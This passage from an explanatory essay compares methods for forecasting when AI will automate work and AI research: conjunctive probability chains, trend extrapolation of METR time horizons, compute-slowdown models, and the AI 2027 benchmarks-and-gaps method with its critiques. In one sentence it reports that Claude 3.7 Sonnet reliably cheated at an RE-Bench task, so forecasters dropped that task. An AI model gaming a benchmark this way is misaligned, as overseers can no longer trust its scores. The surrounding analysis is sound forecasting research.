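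| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not push the milestone past 2043 | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
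| Severe economic depressions do not | 95% |

Multiplying the step probabilities gives 0.4%. None of them looks outlandish individually, but together they produce a very confident forecast. Their geometric mean is about 58%. If it were 79%, the forecast would be about 10%, or 25 times as high.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the chain was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go right separately. Better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and more capable AI could make do with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, when the right answer is 50%.

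Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional, which addressed the problem of correlation. When another reader raised the same concern about chip production and running costs, they agreed that the factors were "massively correlated" and said their unconditional forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46%. Christiano answered that conditional probabilities did not resolve his objection. As in the 100-fold example, a correct conditional probability for one route still leaves out the other routes.

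He also found the steps too poorly defined to give his own probabilities for them, which the paper's defenders had asked critics to do. For instance, if an hour of human-equivalent AI work costs less than $25, much of the milestone seems to have been reached already, so it is unclear what the later steps add.

The two sides also disagreed about wars and other disruptions. Christiano argued that a war makes AI harder to build but not impossible, so forecasters should treat such setbacks as delays and combine them. The authors said they had already allowed for this, since their 70% was the chance that no war would delay the milestone beyond 2043. A three-year delay would push the milestone past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042, but not if it would have arrived in 2035. The authors expected any success to come near the deadline, so they thought even a short delay could cause the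 milestone to miss it. Christiano also thought the list was one-sided, because it included adjustments for events that slow progress but none for events that speed it up.

Both sides thought a major source of their disagreement was how fast AI would speed up its own development. The authors accepted that if this happened quickly, their probabilities would look too low and too independent. Christiano also doubted that this kind of forecast would have done well on historical examples, but said good results in practice would outweigh his theoretical objections. One author had a strong record in forecasting tournaments but advised against putting too much weight on it.

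Nobody can score the forecast until the milestone arrives or 2043 ends, but evidence on some of the disputed points has moved towards Christiano's view. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by late 2026, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development substantially. The forecast's lowest probability was for the step on running costs, which already look manageable for some work. The Anthropic agents that beat two human researchers on a narrow, clearly scored problem cost about $22 an hour in computing power. That is only one task, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test were also cheap, but experts rejected the papers they wrote.

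Physical work is still a separate obstacle. The authors noted that plenty of people would control robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hire them, which suggests that robot bodies are a limitation even when people control them. Christiano thought sufficiently capable AI could use existing robots, and that automated research would speed up the rest. Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, it will not meet the authors' definition until AI can also do jobs like nursing and plumbing. But its arrival would be a reason to raise several of their probabilities at once, because the same system could improve algorithms, cut running costs and help design better robots.

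## Does a trend already allow for bottlenecks?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lowered the probability of their milestone for every obstacle they listed. A forecaster who instead extends a measured trend, and then adds a delay for each obstacle she can name, may count some of them twice. AI researchers ran into plenty of obstacles during the years the trend covers, and the measured rate of improvement already reflects them. But the trend only allows for obstacles like those, and only on the tasks it measures.

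### The double-counting argument

AI's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In those years, developers dealt with chip shortages, unreliable training runs and models that could not correct their own mistakes. The time they lost is part of why each doubling took as long as it did.

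Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours and a milestone requires a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon has to grow about tenfold, which takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. Suppose also that a typical four-month doubling in the past included three months of steady progress and one month of being stuck. The 14-month estimate then already includes more than three months of being stuck. A forecaster who thinks of three obstacles and adds a month for each has counted the same kind of delay twice.

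Adding a year for one obstacle is a much bigger claim. It would lengthen the wait to about 26 months and the average doubling time to about seven and a half months. The forecaster would be predicting that progress will slow to slightly below its average pace since 2019, and she should ask whether she believes that.

A forecaster might have good reason to add time to a trend-based forecast for a new obstacle. Perhaps nothing in the period she measured held up progress for as long, and researchers can't work around this obstacle while they wait. If the trend already allows a month for a typical obstacle and this one would take 12, she should add 11 months. If she thinks the obstacle has only a one-in-four chance of arising, the expected extra delay is about three months, and she should mostly give more probability to late dates instead of moving the whole forecast.

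The memory breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott thought AI needed is a harder case. They said it would be about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, which are part of the trend since 2019. The long-run trend therefore already allows for an occasional breakthrough of this size, and the need for another is not by itself a reason to lengthen the timeline.

The recent, faster trend is less reassuring because it covers only a few years and one very successful breakthrough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds that progress among the best models sped up 1.95-fold from about April 2024. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. A forecaster who uses the four-month doubling time assumes that similarly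 lucky breakthroughs will follow, or that AI's help with research will replace them.

Forecasters can double-count reasons for fast progress too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt explains why he now expects AI research to be automated sooner. More useful AI should speed up research, but he notes that his earlier forecast already assumed this would happen as automation came closer, so he counts only the speedup that came sooner than he expected.

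For years, chip makers jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which had tables of what each future generation of chips would need. Red cells marked needs that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory, and engineers called the place where these cells piled up the "red brick wall". Transistors kept shrinking anyway. For example, the insulating layer inside them was becoming so thin that current leaked through it, but in 2007 Intel began selling chips with a different insulator. A forecaster who had added a year for every red cell would have been far too pessimistic.

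The roadmap probably helped make this possible by showing companies which problems to work on. Processor clock speeds had also risen steadily for decades, but they levelled off at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. To predict which of the two trends was about to end, a forecaster would have needed to know which problem had no practical way around it, rather than how many problems were unsolved.

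*Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against their costs in 2019. Forecasts that extended past cost declines did better overall than experts' estimates, although both usually predicted too little progress. This is indirect evidence about bottlenecks, since experts can be too cautious without having added up obstacles.

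### When an input stops growing

The time horizon grew while AI companies were using far more computing power every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

Their model has two equations. In the first, an AI's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

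Y = F(A × C)

The second is the equation for software progress from earlier, except that the research input E is now experiment compute instead of labour:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If experiment compute grows at a steady percentage rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. It cannot grow faster for long, because ideas would become harder to find too quickly for the extra compute to compensate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate.

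The last step uses the historical record. Both compute and the time horizon have grown at constant rates, so a given percentage rise in effective compute must have brought about the same percentage rise in the horizon each time. If ε stands for that ratio, then

growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Everything on the right except compute growth is constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

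The model's dates are based on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays more demanding milestones by longer because more of the wait comes after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two more years, and every 12 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives after three years instead of two and a half. One eight doublings away arrives after six years instead of four.

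To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so they differ mostly in compute. As the theory predicts, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

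The main weakness of this model is that research labour has no effect. Adding human staff to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But the model also rules out faster progress from AI labour, and METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If AI can keep speeding up research with the same chips, the delays will be shorter than the model implies.

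The dates are also out of date because METR updated its time-horizon chart in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a horizon of a working month is two doublings, or about seven months, away. AI would reach that milestone before the projected slowdown began, so adding a delay for compute to its date would be a mistake. The slowdown would still matter for a milestone that required a horizon of several years. Greenblatt, who expects compute growth to start slowing within about three years, can therefore reasonably push back his later dates without changing his earliest ones.

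### When the measure leaves out the step that matters

The AI Futures Project calls METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR runs the AI on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

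| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on new tasks |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. The time-horizon measure therefore became unreliable once AI could do most of the long ones. Only 19 of the software tasks METR used for Opus 4.6 were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take more than 14 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end, which is as long as it would take to grow from 16 hours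 to a working month.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but the problem remains, according to the title of its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the recorded human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast by about four or five months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate,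 and the public data are not enough to check this.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only the tasks in the set. Epoch AI notes that training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, without a clear standard of success. METR's update includes some tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

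Greenblatt thinks the most important difference between tasks is how easily someone can check the result. He distinguishes tasks that an AI can easily check itself, tasks that a company can check during training but the AI cannot check while working, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In March 2026 he estimated that AI's 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be only about four times as long.

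This is because the AI can write tests and keep changing its program until it passes them. Most mistakes do little harm because a test will eventually catch them. An AI that can always notice and fix its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so beyond some point, each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before. Companies can also train AI on these tasks more easily.

In Greenblatt's own trials, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two very large software projects. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each.

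Most AI research does not fit his easiest category, because checking the result requires an expensive experiment or good judgement. He nevertheless roughly doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. He thinks AI that is extremely good at the easy tasks will speed up some of the rest, and its success on the easy tasks raised his opinion of AI in general. This is a sensible way to use a trend that covers only part of the work, because he changed his forecast without assuming that a horizon of several months on the easiest tasks also applied to research.

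He also predicted that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of the easy kind would be years to decades. METR's November figures are not enough to test this prediction because they cover a mixture of tasks. If the horizon on that mixture is 40 hours and the gap is still 20-fold, the horizon on the easy tasks is about 800 hours, or five working months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the gap would need to have grown to at least 50-fold for the prediction to be right. Greenblatt considered a gap of well over 100-fold plausible even in March.

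But he also thought AI's horizon was two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing quickly. Newer figures suggest that the gap is larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

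A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the midpoints of these two ranges, gives a rough time horizon for each month. At 50% success, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, which means a doubling every five months. At 80% success, it rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. Extending each trend to a working month gives very different waits:

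| Tasks and success rate | Latest horizon | Doubling time | Wait for a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 14 years |

The last two rows are far too rough to use as forecasts, since each trend rests on two months of data and a small error in the March figures would greatly change the doubling time. But they show how much a trend-based forecast depends on the choice of tasks and success rate.

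In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a stronger conclusion from the company data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and at nine minutes at Google. The horizons that other forecasters derive from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He argues that the gap is growing and that the well-known charts badly mislead people about AI research.

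Part of the gap comes from how people count hours. METR times skilled people who may be new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, the 18-fold difference between the first two rows of the table could shrink to less than twofold, which would fit Greenblatt's account after all. The difference in growth at 80% success is harder to explain. METR's trend at 50% success does not include AI's unreliability on real research, so a forecaster who adds time for it is not double-counting.

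### When a different step becomes the limit

A trend can also end because progress on one step has made another step the slowest. In the ten-day research project described earlier, coding took four days and everything else took six. Suppose AI halves the coding time every year and improves nothing else. The project takes eight days after one year, seven after two, 6.5 after three and 6.25 after four. A forecaster who extended the first year's 20% reduction would expect the project to take about four days after four years, which is impossible while the other steps still take six. The slowdown caused by those steps does not appear in the first year's data, so she would be right to allow for it separately.

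McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied a more general version of this in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In their model, a product has many components, and changing one means changing the others that depend on it. Inventors try random changes to these groups of components and keep the changes that make them cheaper. The more components have to change together, the less often an attempt succeeds. In a simple case, the total number of attempts has to double to halve the cost of a component that stands alone. If three components must change together, the total has to grow eightfold.

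When some components are harder to improve than others, the easy ones soon become so cheap that they hardly affect the total cost. The hardest component then makes up most of the remaining cost and determines how fast it falls. From then on, the trend fully reflects the bottleneck, and a forecaster who added a delay for it would count it twice. Before then, the easy components produce much of the improvement, so the trend is too optimistic.

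AI research looks more like the early stage. Coding has improved very quickly, while other tasks have improved unevenly. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Some coding is also hard for the agents, which succeed 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

Experiment compute may be becoming a tighter limit than labour. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. If those losses are equally bad, losing a given share of compute is worse than losing the same share of staff. In the earlier formula, where research output is a power of labour, these answers imply exponents of about 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute, so ten times the labour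 would give about 2.6 times the output. This is a rough guide at best because people answered two separate hypothetical questions, but it is one of the few figures that compare the two inputs directly.

Waiting for the trend to bend is an unreliable way to detect a bottleneck. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling of the rate of progress. It usually took two to three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. A slowdown may be as difficult to spot. Measuring each step separately would give earlier warning. For example, while interpretation was still a small part of the total time, a forecaster could already see that it had not become any faster.

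### A forecast the trend overtook

A January 2026 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR allows a small comparison between a trend and reasoning about steps. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Extrapolating growth since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she set her median higher, at 24, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

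A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Her January error seems to have come from giving more weight to the slow long-run trend than to the recent one, not from adding delays for bottlenecks. At four months per doubling, a horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 48 hours by the end of 2026.

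Cotra's revised guess relied partly on the argument that longer projects are easier to divide. People cannot usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on the one before. They can divide a month-long project much more easily, and a year-long project may be mostly a set of jobs that each take a few weeks. So an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any length, with some AI systems dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But if it worked even partly, the horizon would start growing faster.

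METR's November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, is at the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace. The simple four-month trend has so far been more accurate than her cautious median or her revised guess. But this is only one forecast, the year is not over, and METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind.

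Cotra had no comparable trend to extend for the full automation of AI research. Even after Opus 4.6, she gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. She thought it much more likely within three to five years, but no longer saw any solid trend that could rule out an earlier date.

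## How did the AI 2027 forecast add missing capabilities to a trend?

In April 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters could extend a trend for short, well-defined research tasks, but they had no trend for everything a programmer does at an AI company. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would match the best people on one benchmark, then added time for each ability that the job required but the benchmark didn't test. They called these missing abilities "gaps" and the method "benchmarks and gaps". Readers can see where the forecasters expected delays, but the forecasters mostly guessed how long each gap would last, and those guesses have barely been tested.

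### From a benchmark to the real job

The milestone was the superhuman coder, an earlier and stricter version of the Automated Coder. A company has one if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 such agents. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

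The benchmark was RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. Its tasks include writing training scripts and making code run faster, and each has a numerical score that the AI can check as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. People's median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts.

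The AI 2027 forecast counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly its estimate of the best human's average. It estimated when AI would reach that score by fitting a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the record scores so far. With an assumed ceiling of around 2.0, the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland was less certain of the date and gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031.

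An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still need a lot of supervision on real work. The forecasters listed what else it would have to learn and estimated how long each step would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress:

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete long software projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
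| Engineering complexity | Work in files totalling over 500,000 lines, instead of 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this cheaply and quickly enough to be a superhuman coder | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
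| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each step keeps the requirements of the earlier steps, so the AI has to cross the gaps in order. This helps prevent double-counting, as long as each estimate covers only the extra time needed after the earlier steps. Lifland allowed for this in his estimate of the feedback gap by guessing that an AI able to complete massive coding projects would already be 50% to 90% of the way to working without clear feedback. Without that allowance, his estimate would have been more than four times as long.

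The evidence behind the estimates varied a lot. For the time-horizon gap, Lifland could use METR's measurements. He thought an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have a time horizon of about 2.5 hours at 80% success, and would need one of about 90 hours to close the gap. That is roughly five doublings, which would take 15 months at his median estimate of three months per doubling. His simulation, which also allowed the doubling time to change, gave 18 months.

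He had much less evidence for the other gaps. His 80% range for feedback loops was less than a month to almost four years. Jurkovic compared METR's messy tasks with its tidier ones and found that AI reached the same success rate 7 to 15 months later on the messy ones. He expected the earlier steps to close about half of the feedback gap, but that would still leave 3.5 to 7.5 months, which is more than his median of three. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, noted that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Agents that depend so heavily on a score may struggle when a task has none, which is a reason to take FutureSearch's longer estimate seriously.

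### Following Lifland's numbers to a date

The blogger titotal later examined the model's code and reported in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that Lifland's median estimate for the saturation of RE-Bench was about 1.8 years away, or around the start of 2027. Adding Lifland's 42.5 months for the gaps puts the arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2030.

But the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development during those months. They assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half, and that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimates implied that algorithmic progress would be about 1.2 times its 2024 pace when AI saturated RE-Bench and 8.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrived. Since the computing half would not speed up, overall progress would rise from about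 1.1 times its 2024 pace to 4.75 times.

Under the model's formula for the years in between, 42.5 months of progress would take about 22 months, which moves the date from mid-2030 to late 2028. The full simulation, which draws values from each range instead of using only the medians, gave a median of December 2028.

The assumed speed-up therefore removed more time than the largest gap added. titotal reports that without it, Lifland's median would have been four years later. The difference is probably larger in the simulation than in this calculation because growth in computing power and research staff also slows in the model towards the end of the decade, which would delay a later arrival further.

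Errors in the gap estimates are likely to go in the same direction, so Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, which makes very late dates more likely. Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to after 2050.

FutureSearch's median date was 2032. Its forecasters expected a shorter time-horizon gap than Lifland did, but longer gaps everywhere else. Feedback loops, engineering complexity and unforeseen gaps account for most of the difference. Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters were fairly close on the part they could measure, and disagreed mostly about how much the benchmark left out.

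### Extending the time-horizon trend instead

The same forecast included a simpler method, which extended METR's time-horizon trend to the superhuman coder. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% success and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters then added about four months for cost and speed, and again shortened the timeline because they expected AI to help with research.

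This method also accounts for missing abilities, by raising the required time horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because they leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts and were new to the work. This 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 4.5 months each. The corresponding gaps in his other method (all except time horizon, cost and speed) add up to 17.6 months.

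The two methods therefore allow about the same amount of time for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Lifland gave more weight to the gap method because he thought it was useful to model the gaps explicitly. If someone disagrees with his figure of ten years, it is hard to tell which missing ability they disagree about.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, with 80% range | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
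|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

Accounting for the missing capabilities pushed Lifland's median later by a little over a year, from August 2027 to December 2028. Forecasters differed by more than that when they estimated the same gaps, with medians about five years apart, from Jurkovic's 2027 to FutureSearch's 2032.

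### Did the curve's shape decide the date?

titotal, a computational physicist, argued that the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve did more than the data to determine the date. Lifland put 45% on steady doubling and 45% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% was for doublings that get slower.)

The choice matters over a long extrapolation. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or about 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 37 months, without counting any speedup of research from AI.

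If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, wherever it starts. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

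METR's data could not show which shape was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 measurements, and both fitted about equally well. One projected an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other projected a horizon of a few months.

This objection is strong against the time-horizon method but much weaker against the gap method, where the trend has to cover only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a steady pace, or about 12 if each is 10% shorter than the last. titotal accepts that the shape of the trend has little effect there, but thinks the gap method is in many ways worse because it adds more guesses.

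The forecasters also had to choose a ceiling for RE-Bench scores. They tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and found that the date changed little. But all of these are above 1.5, the score they counted as saturation. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve implied that AI had already nearly reached it. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this made no sense because METR's reference solutions scored 1.0, about twice the fitted ceiling. They were right to reject it, but their own ceiling still came from judgement about what was achievable, not from the trend in AI scores.

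The fitted curve also had no direct effect on the forecast. titotal found the code used date ranges the forecasters had entered by hand. The forecasters had published those ranges and said they had used the curve to help choose them, but a casual reader could easily have thought the simulation extended the RE-Bench trend.

titotal said less about the gaps, partly because nobody can check guesses about technology that does not exist yet. One criticism was that Lifland had been inconsistent about engineering complexity. He treated the larger codebases as two doublings of three months each, then halved the total because nothing else would be getting harder. But if doublings keep getting shorter, each would take only about 1.2 months by then. Correcting this would cut the gap from 3 months to 1.2, so the mistake hardly matters, and it made the forecast later.

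### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In December 2025 they published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which accepts several criticisms but defends superexponential growth. By then they thought they should have given such growth a probability above 45%.

AI 2027 argues that an AI better than people at every coding task could complete any coding task that people can, however long it takes them. METR measures an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take people, so this AI's horizon would be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. AI 2027 also suggests that long tasks have more in common with each other than short tasks do. A two-year project requires much the same planning and correction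 of mistakes as a one-year project, so an AI that can do a one-year project should soon be able to do a two-year one.

The forecasters think the nanosecond test is unfair because a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time as well as a shorter horizon. This is a good answer, but it shows only that growth should speed up eventually, and the forecast date depends on when and by how much. Lifland compared the curve with his own intuitions about coding and found it too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the same kind of curve because he had not found a better one that was equally simple.

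titotal also found a sign of a real error by running the model backwards. For 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6 times normal, as though AI had been slowing researchers down. The cause was a bug in how the code estimated AI's help between the start and the superhuman coder. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1x and 8.5x, the code used 3.06x, the geometric mean of the two. Lifland had meant to apply this calculation only to the part above 1x, which gives 1.87x.

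Fixing the bug moved the time-horizon method's median nine months later. In the gap-method calculation above, the 22 months would become about 26.

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted better for software progress becoming harder over time, and it alone added 8 months to the gap method's forecast and 13 months to the time-horizon method's. Lifland's median in the gap method moved from December 2028 to March 2030, although he had not changed his estimates of the gaps.

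In the time-horizon method, the corrections together moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The December reply describes changes of this size as normal for such an uncertain subject. That is fair, but a forecast's 80% range does not include the chance that its code is wrong, and here fixing the model delayed the median by more than two years.

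The forecasters agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose and dropped it. Their next model can still include a gap between benchmarks and real work, but it does not divide that gap into parts. They also added a warning to the original forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They still think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

According to Zvi's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and titotal is sometimes too strict about this. Past data would not settle the dispute over the gap method anyway, because no AI had yet crossed any of the gaps.

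### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1x means exactly as fast as in the scenario. For example, in the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April, and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which on a simple calculation is a third of the predicted pace.

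Overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. This figure depends on how the predictions are combined, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Some individual scores are hard to interpret. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model where a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the same month as in the scenario. But they grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

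AI's uplift to research scored just 17%. An *AI 2027* co-author commented on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was growing. AI Futures Project says its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because *AI 2027* was written before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as that original estimate, so uplift appeared to have barely grown.

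By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a constant 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication, between about mid-2027 and the start of 2028.

That would be later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median from the gap method. Arrival in December 2028 would have required progress to average only about 52% of the scenario's pace. Progress can therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* and still faster than Lifland's median implies. The comparison is rough because the scenario's progress speeds up over time, so a constant percentage may not hold.

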